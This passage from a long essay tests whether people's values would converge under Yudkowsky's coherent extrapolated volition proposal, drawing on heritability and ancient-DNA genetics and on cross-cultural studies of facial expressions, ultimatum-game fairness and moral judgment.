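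Washing out could also go too far, because nearly everything people care about has some accident in its history. A Norwegian who realizes that she would have loved Danish if she had been born in Denmark will probably go on loving Norwegian, and few people would call that an error. Such attachments do little harm to coherence, because she and the Danes can agree that each nation should keep its language. A learned value that applies to everyone is harder to accommodate. The man who grew up believing that nobody should kill animals for food cannot accept a rule that lets each people keep its own diet.

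Having "grown up farther together" might do more than information could, because everyone would have the same experiences from some point on. If shared life removed 5% of the remaining difference between two people each year, about 8% of it would be left after fifty years. But if early experience fixes some goals for good, as it does in the machines, differences in those goals would remain. Learned values probably include both kinds, and we can't tell from the machines which are which.

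Yudkowsky's proposal depended on upbringing mattering rather little. He held that a sound plan should have turned out well even if Archimedes had built the AI, and when a commenter pressed him, he said that CEV ought to work on hunter-gatherers too. He excluded apes, saying that they were outside his moral frame of reference and that their volitions would produce different results. This fits the genetic argument, which implies a division between species rather than between cultures. But he presented working across cultures as a requirement for the procedure, and he offered no evidence that ancient foragers and modern city-dwellers would end up wanting similar worlds.

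### Reactions that evolved for other cases

Another commenter, Roko, thought that humans do share a specific set of evolved "yuck" reactions and their pleasant opposites. But he argued that these cover only the situations our ancestors were likely to meet. Abortion was probably not one of them, so people have to compare it with something that was. If they think of it as helping a fellow tribe member, they support it, and if they think of it as infanticide, they oppose it. The shared reactions don't determine which comparison to make.

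Roko first concluded that on questions without an ancestral precedent, we should expect little more moral agreement among humans than among rational AIs, apart from the effects of shared biases. He cited the quarrels among moral philosophers, religions and political parties. Sebastian Hagen, another commenter, replied that the reactions remain the basis of people's moral reasoning even when they give no direct answer, and Roko moderated his position. Hagen's point seems right. The two sides of the abortion debate appeal to care for a child or for a woman, and a machine that wanted paperclips would be indifferent to both. The reactions limit the answers people find plausible, but on abortion they still leave at least two.

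Yudkowsky asked why people with the same reactions would direct them at different targets if they knew everything about the developing fetus. Full knowledge would remove some of the disagreement. But a fetus is like a newborn in some ways and unlike one in others, and knowledge makes both clearer. People would still have to decide how much each should count, which would put them in the same position as Ann and Ben.

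Yudkowsky also remarked that quite a few hunter-gatherer tribes practise infanticide as birth control. This counts against Roko's premise, because it suggests that our ancestors did face a question much like abortion. It doesn't help Yudkowsky much either, because if people met the question for thousands of generations and some still killed newborns while others condemned it, evolved reactions left room for disagreement even in familiar cases. He could answer that the foragers killed only when they could not feed another child, and grieved over it as anyone would. Their circumstances would then explain the difference, as step 3 of the argument supposes. Knowing that a tribe practises infanticide does not tell us which account is true because, as Brandt pointed out, reports of what people do often leave out the beliefs behind it.

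Yudkowsky doubts that fully informed people would still want to enforce a view about abortion. This is reasonable for people who find abortion merely distasteful, but much less convincing for those who still see it as infanticide, because almost nobody who believes that a neighbour is killing children thinks it is only the neighbour's business.

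## What genetics has since found about inherited differences

Ann and Ben disagreed about the curfew because they gave safety and freedom different weights, but the example did not cover where those weights came from. According to step 3 of the argument from shared design, differences in values come mostly from beliefs, mistakes and circumstances, and inheritance plays only a small quantitative part. Since 1990 researchers have tried to measure that part, first by studying twins and later directly from DNA.

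### What a twin study estimates

Identical twins have nearly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike, genes are the likely reason. If identical twins' scores on an anxiety questionnaire correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, half of the varying genes account for the difference of 0.20, and all of them account for 0.40. The heritability is then 40%, which is the share of the variance in scores that goes with genetic differences. The shared home accounts for the remaining 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation. The other 55% of the variance comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including private experiences, chance and errors in the questionnaire.

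The twin method assumes that parents and friends don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, the heritability estimate is too high. It is also too high if the trait depends on particular combinations of genes, because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few.

If anxiety has a heritability of 40%, genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in anxiety within one population in its present circumstances, not 40% of any one person's anxiety. *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, a study of a formerly foraging people in Paraguay, notes that height and children's intelligence have tended to be less heritable in harsher environments. A heritable trait can be easy to correct, as short sight is with glasses.

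A twin study also doesn't show how genes produce their effect. A woman born very curious may read about factory farming and give up meat, while her less curious neighbour never hears of it. In a twin study, part of this difference would count as genetic, although the neighbour might also give up meat if somebody told her the facts. So a value can be heritable and still depend on knowledge. Conversely, the Norwegian's love of her language is learned, but no argument is likely to change it.

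### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality by the "Big Five" traits of neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress), extraversion, openness to new experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people that estimated the heritability of personality at about 40%. Twin studies tended to give higher estimates than studies of families and adopted children.

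Researchers can also estimate heritability without twins, by testing whether pairs of unrelated people who share slightly more of the common genetic variants are also slightly more alike. This method uses thousands of people and avoids the assumption about how people treat twins, but it misses rare variants, and its estimates are much lower. Power and Pluess (2015), in *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, studied 5,011 European adults and found 15% for neuroticism, 21% for openness and nothing reliable for the other three traits. Those two figures are imprecise, with standard errors of eight percentage points. In people of Han Chinese ancestry, *SNP-based heritability estimates of the personality dimensions and polygenic prediction* reports about 10% for neuroticism and a negligible share for the Big Five. (SNPs are single-letter differences in DNA.) Ted Schwaba and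 colleagues (2025) pooled data on more than 600,000 people and found that common variants explained about 5% to 9% of the variation in each trait.

Rare variants and combinations of genes probably account for some of the gap between 40% and 9%, and twin studies may overstate the total, but nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

### Moral attitudes and psychopathic traits

Personality affects what people want, but some twin studies measure moral attitudes directly. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, holds that moral judgement rests on at least five partly inborn concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty and purity. The political scientist Kevin Smith set out to confirm that individual differences in these concerns are heritable and stable, but he and his colleagues found little evidence of either, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's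 *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology*. Haidt reviewed an earlier version of their paper in 2014 and objected that the first round of the twin study had measured the concerns badly. He posted the review on the website of his book, *The Righteous Mind*.

Zakharin and Bates (2022) tried again with two twin studies and 2,020 participants. They used a statistical model that estimates the heritability of an underlying concern and excludes the noise in single questions. Genes accounted for about half of the variation in concern for individuals (care and fairness) and about two thirds of the variation in concern for the group (loyalty, authority and purity). These estimates are more convincing than Smith's null result if Haidt was right about the questionnaire, though removing the noise also makes any heritability estimate larger.

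PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes a later study by Bates of utilitarian attitudes in 439 identical and 627 fraternal Australian twins. Heritability was 58% for scores on "impartial beneficence", the belief that we should promote everyone's welfare without favouring anybody, and 42% for scores on willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Impartial beneficence is close to *w* in the example of the two parents, the weight a person gives to a stranger's child. Agreeing with a questionnaire statement is much easier than giving up a dose of medicine, but the result suggests that people differ by inheritance in something that determines whether their wishes conflict.

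Twin studies have also examined the basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified, such as security, power and benevolence. These studies have been fairly small, and their heritability estimates vary too much to support a single figure.

Psychopathic traits matter most to Yudkowsky's example of the pill. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old British twins whose teachers had rated them for callousness, such as a lack of guilt or empathy. Among the most callous children, genes accounted for about 67% of the difference from the average child, and the shared home for almost none of it. In 2013 Viding and colleagues applied the DNA method to 2,930 children from the same research programme. The twin method again gave a high heritability for callousness, but common variants explained almost none of it. Either rare variants and combinations of genes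 matter a lot here, or the twin method is misleading. The children's ratings formed a continuous range, so high heritability at the extreme doesn't imply that psychopaths are a separate kind of person.

### Why selection has not removed the differences

If one level of anxiety or kindness were best for reproduction, selection should long ago have removed the genetic variants that push people away from it. *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* (2007), by Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller, compares three explanations for why those variants persist.

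| Explanation | Why differences persist | What to expect in DNA | Fits which picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | The variants hardly affect reproduction | Many common variants; inbreeding does no harm | Noise around one design |
| Mutation–selection balance | New harmful mutations replace those that selection removes | Many rare variants, with the most harmful the rarest; inbreeding has bad effects | Noise around one design |
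| Balancing selection | The best level depends on local conditions or on how common it is | Some old variants at middling frequencies | Several good settings, possibly lasting types |

Mutation can maintain a surprising amount of variety. Suppose that harmful versions of a gene arise in one of every 100,000 copies each generation, and that each reduces its carrier's number of offspring by 1%. The harmful versions then settle at a frequency of 0.1%. If 2,000 such genes affect a trait, people share the same design but have different faults in it. They carry four harmful copies on average, and about 80% of people carry between two and six.

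Penke and his co-authors thought this explained differences in intelligence. For personality, they favoured balancing selection, because a bold person may do well in one place and badly in another. The psychologist Daniel Nettle had similarly proposed, for example, that extraversion brings more mates but also more danger, and that neuroticism brings vigilance but also stress.

Five years later, Verweij and colleagues (2012), in *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality*, tested the explanations on more than 8,000 people. Common variants accounted for only 7.2% of the variation in personality on average, compared with the roughly 30% that studies of twins and families attribute to genes. People whose parents were distantly related also had slightly less socially desirable scores on three of the four personality dimensions. Inbreeding makes people more likely to inherit two copies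 of a rare harmful variant, so both results fit mutation–selection balance.

Fieder and Huber found much the same in about 7,800 people, mostly Wisconsin high-school graduates of 1957 and their siblings. Those with more signs of inbreeding in their DNA were less open and, less consistently, less agreeable and conscientious. An increase of one standard deviation in inbreeding went with a drop of only about 0.04 standard deviations in openness, so inbreeding explains less than 0.2% of the differences in openness between people. Parents from the same small community may also have raised their children more traditionally, and statistical controls for ancestry may not remove this influence completely. Fieder and Huber speculate that being less open could have been useful where strangers brought disease or war. If so, a trait that looks like damage today may once have been an advantage.

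Larger genetic studies have mostly supported the view that selection is removing harmful variants. Del Giudice (2025), in *Are heritable individual differences just genetic noise?*, describes the usual pattern, in which thousands of variants affect a trait and those with large effects tend to be rarer and younger than those with small ones. Direct tests for balancing selection have mostly failed to detect it. Del Giudice argues that these findings don't establish that inherited differences are useless or harmful, as some researchers conclude, because the tests are less informative than many people believe and the usual pattern is compatible with several evolutionary histories, including some in which the differences are useful.

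He may be right, but useful differences would still not divide people into types. Thousands of small effects produce a smooth range of people, as with height. Distinct kinds, like the ruff's three types of male, would require a genetic switch or a linked block of genes with a large effect. Fieder and Huber cite a study of up to 682,688 people that found many variants related to the Big Five personality traits, each with a small effect. Researchers would very probably have found a common switch between two personalities by now, but they could have missed a rare one, or one that affects something the questionnaires don't measure.

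The origin of a difference also doesn't settle what a person would want done about it. Someone may inherit a short temper because of slightly harmful mutations and still see it as the part of himself that stands up to bullies.

### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Tooby and Cosmides expected selection to adjust settings such as the threshold for anger only slowly, and to a limited extent. Gregory Cochran, a physicist turned anthropologist, and the anthropologist Henry Harpending disputed that the adjustment would be slow in *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009). Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), a post on LessWrong, summarized the book and presented it as a challenge to the site's prevailing belief in psychological unity.

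Cochran and Harpending accept that 50,000 years is too short for new complex adaptations. But they argue that minor changes can spread quickly and have large effects, and that a useless adaptation can disappear within a few thousand years, as sight does in cave fish. A Russian breeder produced friendly foxes from wild ones in only forty years. In central and northern Europe, no adults could digest milk 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, and about 80% can now. These examples show that selection can work fast, but not that it changed human minds differently in different places. For that claim, they rely largely on historical conjecture, for instance that farming states killed troublemakers and so bred submissive subjects. A commenter on Sotala's post pointed out that rulers left more descendants than their subjects, so selection may have favoured a mixture of aggression and submissiveness.

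Another commenter thought autism was a more relevant difference, because he believed it draws people to consistent, calculating moral theories such as utilitarianism. Someone replied that there must have been autistic people before Jeremy Bentham founded utilitarianism, and that in the Middle Ages they probably worked on convoluted theology. Both were guessing, but the reply raises the useful possibility that people inherit a liking for systems and get the particular system from their culture. If so, learning about other systems could still change their minds.

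Much better evidence about recent selection now comes from DNA in ancient skeletons. David Reich's laboratory at Harvard published Akbari, Barton and colleagues (2024), *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA*, a study of 8,433 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. The final version, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, covers 15,836 people spanning 18,000 years. Because a variant may become more common when people who carry it move in, the researchers estimated how closely each person was related to every other. They then tested whether the date when people lived helped predict which variants they had, after accounting for relatedness.

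The researchers found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly pushed a variant up or down. The typical advantage was 0.86% per generation, enough to take a variant from 1% of the population's gene copies to about 18% in 10,000 years. So Tooby and Cosmides seem to have underestimated the speed of selection. But the strongest signals involved immunity and the blood, and variants with strong evidence of selection were no more likely than others to affect psychiatric traits. The researchers also point out that very few variants are universal in one human population and absent from another, as one would expect if everybody shares the same design.

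Critics had reason to doubt such scans. Of the 38 places in the genome that earlier studies had reported as under selection (outside a group of immune genes), 20 failed the new test, mostly because those studies had mistaken migration for selection. Simon and Coop (2024) concluded that migration and chance explain nearly all the changes in variant frequencies over 5,000 years. Akbari and colleagues reply that the findings are compatible, because they too attribute only about 2% of the change to steady selection, and the total change is large enough that 2% still involves thousands of places.

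### Polygenic scores and what they can't show

The 2026 paper's results on behaviour, which attract the most attention, depend on polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up thousands of variants in a person's DNA, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people living now. Over 10,000 years, the average score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for smoking fell by 0.68. The scores for intelligence tests, years of schooling and household income rose by 0.74, 0.63 and 1.12. Most of the rise in these three scores happened more than 2,000 years ago.

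These are changes in scores, which predict the traits themselves only weakly. If a score explained 10% of the variance in test results, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would correspond to a rise of about 0.23 standard deviations in the results, and only if the variants had the same effects in the past, which they may well not have. Europeans had no tobacco until after 1492, so selection in the Bronze Age can't have acted on smoking, and it can't have acted on modern income either. The variants must have had other effects that mattered then. Akbari and colleagues note that the variants linked with schooling largely overlap with those linked with a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism. They could not tell whether the schooling signal came from cognitive ability or from other traits. In Iceland over the past century, selection lowered the schooling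 score.

The signal in the DNA is probably real. The schooling result held up when the researchers repeated the test with effect sizes from East Asians, whose ancestry can't create the same false trend. Effect sizes from comparisons within families, which remove most differences in upbringing, gave much weaker evidence in the same direction. None of the twelve traits the paper highlights is a moral attitude, so the study provides no direct evidence about whether selection changed what people value.

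Geneticists warn strongly against using such scores to rank living populations. A score works best in people like those in whom researchers measured the effects. The variants it counts are often only markers that lie near the causal ones, and in another population the two may not occur together. Differences in environment can also bias the score. If northerners are taller because they eat better, any variant that is more common in the north will seem to increase height. Mashaal Sohail and colleagues (2019) showed that errors of this kind had exaggerated earlier evidence of selection on height in Europe. In the ancient DNA, too, a simple analysis gave an extremely significant trend in height, which vanished when Akbari and colleagues corrected for ancestry.

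High heritability within populations doesn't show that differences between them are genetic. In the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard illustration, someone sows half of a mixed bag of seed in rich soil and half in poor soil. Differences in height within each plot may be entirely genetic, while the difference between the plots is entirely due to soil. The same caution applies to scores for income and schooling, which depend on what a particular society rewards. Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025) make this point in their title, *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024) adds that genetic data refute the idea that humanity divides into races, and criticizes naive racial readings of data on health and intelligence.

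### Same design, different settings

Nearly all the inherited differences that twin and DNA studies have found are differences of degree, which Tooby and Cosmides allowed for. But step 3 also requires the differences to be small, and a heritability of 40% can leave a lot of disagreement.

If everyone had the same experiences, which is the most that having "grown up farther together" could achieve, the variance of a trait with a heritability of 40% would fall to 40% of its present value. The typical gap between two people is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it would still be 63% of its present size. Part of the present gap is error in the questionnaires, so the real differences would shrink by even less. The remaining gap might be smaller if some genes work through what people learn, for example by making them more curious, because equal experience would also equalize knowledge,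 but nothing in the calculation brings the gap close to zero.

Ann's weight on safety was 0.5 and Ben's was 0.3, and anyone above about 0.436 preferred the curfew to doing nothing. If shared experience moved both towards the midpoint and left 63% of the gap, Ann would be at 0.463 and Ben at 0.337, and they would still disagree. If heritability were only 10%, about what common variants alone explain for personality, 32% of the gap would remain. Ann would then be at 0.432, just below the threshold, and would agree with Ben. So whether two people with the same mental design end up agreeing about a curfew can depend on which current estimate of heritability is right.

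## What experiments across societies have found about shared psychology

The argument from shared design claims, in steps 1 and 2, that people who grew up in very different societies have the same mental mechanisms. Twin and DNA studies can't test this because they compare people within one population, usually one of European descent. To test it, researchers have taken the same photographs, games and stories to city dwellers, whale hunters, herders and foragers.

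### Faces

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky writes that people in every known culture show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions. He finds this startling because there is no obvious reason why natural selection would have paired smiling with joy rather than fear. If these expressions are universal, people probably inherited the same wiring for them.

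He cites nobody for this, but LessWrong's *human universal* entry, which repeats the claim, points to the American psychologist Paul Ekman. Ekman and a colleague, Carroll Izard, separately showed photographs of posed faces to people in several literate countries, who largely agreed about the emotions. According to Ekman (1993), neither man knew about the other's work because an adviser they shared hadn't told them. But the people they tested could have learned the expressions from films and magazines, so Ekman went to the Fore, a people in the highlands of New Guinea who had little contact with the outside world.

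In a 1969 study, Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen asked people to choose one of six emotion words for each face, so guessing would give the expected answer about 17% of the time. According to the results reprinted in Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, at least 82% of the Fore called the smiling face happy, but only about half chose the expected words for fear and anger, and 56% of those who answered in their own language called the sad face angry. Americans chose the expected word 69% to 97% of the time.

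Ekman and Friesen suspected that translated words were part of the difficulty, so in 1971 they told 189 Fore adults short stories instead, such as "his child has died, and he feels very sad". The adults then picked the matching face from three photographs. For the anger story, 82% to 87% chose correctly, and for the sadness story, 69% to 87% did. For the fear story, up to 87% chose correctly when neither of the other photographs showed surprise, but only 28% to 52% did when one of them showed it. A group of 130 children did at least as well as the adults, but they chose between only two photographs and never saw a surprised face with the fear story. Americans could also recognize most of the expressions that Fore people posed for the camera.

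Maria Gendron and Lisa Feldman Barrett, American psychologists who think people learn their emotion concepts, objected that a story or a list of words gives participants the categories that the experiment is supposed to find. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) showed 36 photographs to 54 Himba, herders in remote north-western Namibia, and to 67 visitors at a science museum in Boston. The photographs showed six people, each posing five emotions and a neutral face. Half of each group sorted them into piles of people feeling the same emotion without being given any categories, while the other half repeatedly heard the words for the six expressions.

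The Himba who sorted freely put the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed faces together, but mixed the scowling, pouting and nose-wrinkling ones. Most of their labels described actions, such as laughing or looking at something. Even the Americans mixed sad with disgusted faces unless they heard emotion words. Across both conditions, the Himba put about 50% of the photographs in piles where the emotion shown was the most common one, compared with 67% for the Americans.

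This shows that people don't all sort faces into Ekman's six categories of their own accord. The Himba might still match a scowl to anger if asked, because a person can sort by action and still know what the actor feels. Gendron and her colleagues also had no figure for what random sorting would produce. In the earlier studies, the story told listeners which emotion to look for but not which face showed it. If the Fore could only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, they would have done no better than 33% when the story was about anger and the other two faces showed fear and sadness. Of the 31 adults given this choice, 27 got it right.

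Later studies have found less agreement. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed hundreds of experiments and concluded that people scowl when angry and pout when sad more often than chance, but not reliably enough for anyone to read an emotion from a face. In one of the studies they discuss, *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, foragers in northern Tanzania heard a story and chose a face to match it. They did better than chance when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. Only 12 of the 27 Hadza with the least outside contact reliably matched the gasping face to the story about fear, and those with some schooling or knowledge of Swahili did better. In one of the early studies, the Fore who knew more of the outside world also did better, so some of the agreement Ekman found may have come from contact.

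In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) asked 36 adolescents in the Trobriand Islands, off Papua New Guinea, to point to the face of someone feeling a given emotion. All 36 chose the smile for happiness, and 53% chose the pout for sadness. For anger, 56% chose the wide-eyed gasp that Westerners read as fear, and only 6% chose the scowl. The researchers then asked 58 other Trobrianders and 58 pupils in Madrid which of four expressions showed that a person was about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowl, while the Spaniards most often chose the scowl (47%).

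The photographs showed white Westerners, and the participants were between 9 and 17 years old, so adults looking at their neighbours might answer differently. The gasp was also the Trobrianders' most common choice for fear. But the second experiment, which used photographs of a man and a story instead of emotion words, gave the same result on two islands. The researchers connect this result with Maori war dances, in which men make a similar face to frighten the audience. So one of Ekman's six expressions can apparently signal fear in one society and a threat in another.

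Alan Cowen, a psychologist at Berkeley and Google, and his colleagues studied public videos instead of posed photographs. They trained a neural network to recognize 16 facial expressions and ran it on six million videos from 144 countries (Cowen and Prasad, 2021, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*). Other networks labelled the situation in each video, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. The researchers then compared which expressions went with which situations in 12 regions of the world, and found that the regions shared about 70% of these associations. For example, people wore the expression that raters call awe at fireworks and the one they call triumph at sporting events.

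The network learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, and Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* quotes Barrett's warning that it may have picked up their beliefs. Cowen agrees that the study doesn't show what anyone felt. People who upload videos also watch one another's, so the 70% could reflect shared media as well as shared biology. The study is good evidence that modern people's faces move in similar ways in similar situations, but the isolated societies remain a better test of why they do.

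The newest work suggests that facial expressions of emotion vary less across cultures than the things that evoke those emotions. In *Culture shapes how we feel, not how we express*, 7,633 people in 16 countries watched silent videos alone while webcams recorded their faces. People who reported the same feeling made much the same face in every country, but people from distant regions reported different feelings about the same videos. Ekman and his colleagues had allowed for this in 1969, when they wrote that cultures may differ in what evokes an emotion and in what people do about it. This matters for coherence because people can share an expression for disgust and still disagree about which things are disgusting.

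The strongest candidates for universals are fairly general. People everywhere can tell a pleasant face from an unpleasant one, and when asked to choose among faces, nearly every group tested links smiling to happiness. According to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, people in isolated communities in Burkina Faso and Fiji also recognize displays of pride. Yudkowsky's claim that all six emotions have the same expression in every known culture went further than the evidence now supports.

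### Dividing money with strangers

The ultimatum game, a test used by economists, comes closer to measuring what people value. One player, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money will accept any offer, so a proposer who cares only about money and knows this will offer almost nothing.

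*Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* reports that people in rich Western countries usually offer 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game and refuse offers below 20% about half the time. Most players had been students, so Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, pointed out that the uniform results might come from the players' similar backgrounds and not from human nature. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a team of field researchers had therefore run the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the first results in 2001.

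Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm the Peruvian rainforest, to 58% among the Lamelara, Indonesian villagers who hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by elaborate rules. In industrial societies the average is about 44%. The Machiguenga rarely refused even offers of 15%. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts the recipient in debt to the giver.

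A proposer may make a low offer because they expect it to be accepted, not because they are meaner. If responders refuse 15% half the time and almost always accept 40%, a proposer who offers 15% will keep 42.5% on average, while one who offers 40% will keep nearly 60%. Where nobody refuses 15%, a proposer who offers it will keep 85%. So a Machiguenga and a Bostonian who both wanted only money could make very different offers because they know how their neighbours respond. Refusals are better evidence that people want different things. A Bostonian who gives up 15% of the money to punish a stingy stranger wants something that a Machiguenga who accepts it apparently doesn't want, or wants less.

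The team's book, *Foundations of Human Sociality*, reports that no society behaved as pure self-interest predicts. It also reports that a society's involvement in markets and the importance of cooperation in its economy explained a substantial part of the differences between groups, but age, sex and wealth did not. According to *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, a second project brought the total to 24 societies and confirmed the link with markets. People in market societies divided money more evenly with anonymous strangers even when nobody could punish them, which suggests they had come to value fairness and didn't merely fear refusal.

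The usual explanation is that trade with strangers works better where people treat strangers fairly, so those norms spread along with markets and children grow up with them. Causation could also run the other way, with markets taking hold where people already deal fairly. Research in 57 Ethiopian communities, where customary rights tie people to their land, makes it unlikely that fair-minded people move to the markets, but it doesn't rule out that fair-minded villages trade more.

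### The case against Western samples

In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich and the psychologists Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan widened the argument. They called psychology's usual participants WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, home to about 12% of humanity. They then reviewed comparisons between populations in fields from visual perception to moral reasoning, and concluded that WEIRD people are often outliers and so among the worst people to generalize from about the species.

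This objection is to how psychologists infer universals, not to the existence of universals. Henrich and his co-authors listed several, including colour vision, a rough sense of number and Ekman's facial expressions. But we can use the recombination argument to predict what should be universal only if we know which mental capacities are complex adaptations. A psychologist who identifies those capacities by studying American undergraduates may mistake something that Americans learn for a part of the human design.

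Western law and philosophy give great weight to whether a person meant to do harm. In a 2016 study, the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and colleagues tested whether people's moral judgments do the same across societies. They told 322 people in ten societies stories about theft, violence, poisoning and breaking a food taboo, in which the act was either deliberate or accidental. Eight of the societies were small-scale, including the Hadza and the Himba, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. People in every society paid some attention to intentions and excuses, but the amount varied widely. Intention made a great difference to people's judgments in Los Angeles and very little on Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

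Yasawans have a custom of not speculating about what is in other people's minds, which may explain why they give intent less weight when judging harm. *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* (McNamara et al., 2019) tested this explanation in two studies. In the first, Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. In the second, the researchers had some Yasawans think about thoughts before judging, and these people judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents, as North Americans do.

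So the Yasawans could weigh intentions, though their custom had led them not to. That is encouraging for anyone who expects reflection to bring people together, since a few minutes of thinking about minds moved the Yasawans some way towards strangers' judgments. But it isn't clear that they would endorse the changed judgment. If they think it presumptuous to guess at another's thoughts, they may see the experimenters' prompt as an influence to resist, as Bob in Yudkowsky's dialogue sees his Christian upbringing.

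### An illusion that may not depend on culture

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan's first example came from visual perception, not morality. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has fins that open outwards. In a 1960s study by Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits, American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, whereas San foragers from the Kalahari hardly saw the illusion. Segall and his colleagues suggested that people who live among rectangular buildings learn to read such angles as the corners of rooms and walls. If culture can shape even basic visual perception, very little of the mind can safely be called universal.

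*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (2025), by Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone, disputes the claim that people see the Müller-Lyer illusion because they grew up around carpentered corners. Animals such as fish and pigeons see it too, without growing up in carpentered rooms. The illusion works with curves and dots as well as straight lines, and blind people experience it by touch. Children in India who had been blind from birth with cataracts saw it almost immediately after surgery restored their sight, before they could have learned much from looking at corners. Amir and Firestone also found that the old field studies had inconsistent data and weak methods.

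Together these findings make it very unlikely that carpentry creates the illusion, though experience may still make it somewhat stronger or weaker. Culture may also affect vision in other ways. Ivan Kroupin and colleagues showed people the Coffer illusion, a pattern that can look like either rectangles or circles. British and American participants mostly saw rectangles first, while Himba villagers mostly saw circles. Most people can learn to see both, so the difference may lie in what people notice rather than in what their eyes and brains can do.

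Large replication projects have also found less variation than the 2010 article might suggest. For *Many Labs 2* (2018), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychological experiments with about 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories. About half of the effects held up. Those that failed tended to fail everywhere, and the results differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples. Most of the participants were students or internet users, however, so the results are better evidence about people in places like Istanbul and Hong Kong than about foragers such as the Hadza.

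### One adjustable mechanism, or mechanisms that people learn

Most of this variation is consistent with Tooby and Cosmides's view that shared mechanisms respond to local conditions. Children might inherit a capacity to learn what their neighbours count as a fair share, and learn 15% in one village and 50% in another. The Yasawan experiment fits this view well, because the missing response appeared as soon as someone prompted it.

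Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks that culture shapes psychological mechanisms themselves. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she uses reading as her model case. Skilled readers have a brain region that specializes in written words, in much the same place in each person. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so this mechanism can't be a genetic adaptation. Heyes argues that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking develop in a similar way, through teaching and social interaction. She thinks we genetically inherit a "starter kit" that includes a more sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and an unusually powerful general ability to learn.

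Some of the best evidence for her view of mind-reading comes from deaf people in Nicaragua who created a new sign language from the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that the first generation of signers, who had few signs for mental states, did worse than younger signers on a test of understanding that someone can hold a false belief. The older signers improved after learning more of those signs. We'd expect this if people learn to read minds from conversation, but also if everyone inherits the ability and needs language to develop it, as vision needs light to develop.

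Critics of Heyes argue for that second interpretation. Children in very different societies come to understand false beliefs, though at different ages, and all ordinary children learn to speak without formal lessons, while many never learn to read without them. They can also ask why general learning so regularly builds the same mechanisms unless something inherited steers it. Heyes answers that children everywhere face similar problems and have adults to learn from. The disagreement resembles Buller's dispute with Tooby and Cosmides over how much inherited machinery learning requires. Experiments with adults are unlikely to settle it, because both genes and upbringing have already shaped them.

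The adjustable-mechanism reading is better for the argument from shared design because it leaves steps 1 and 2 intact and explains the differences between the Machiguenga and Bostonians by their circumstances, as step 3 requires. If Heyes is right, the recombination argument applies only to the starter kit, which is too general to make people agree about fairness or blame. The mechanisms that people would then build by learning could differ between societies as much as their scripts do.

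Even on the favourable reading, it is unclear where people would converge. If people's idea of a fair share depends on where they grew up, those who "had grown up farther together" might well settle on one figure, but it would be nearer 50% if they had grown up in a market town and perhaps nearer 25% if they had grown up in scattered houses in the forest. Yudkowsky's condition doesn't specify the place. On Heyes's account, the differences might be easier to remove, because just as adults can learn to read, they could presumably learn another society's way of judging. But they would have to want to learn it, and they would use their existing ways of judging to decide whether to.

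## What worldwide studies of moral values have found

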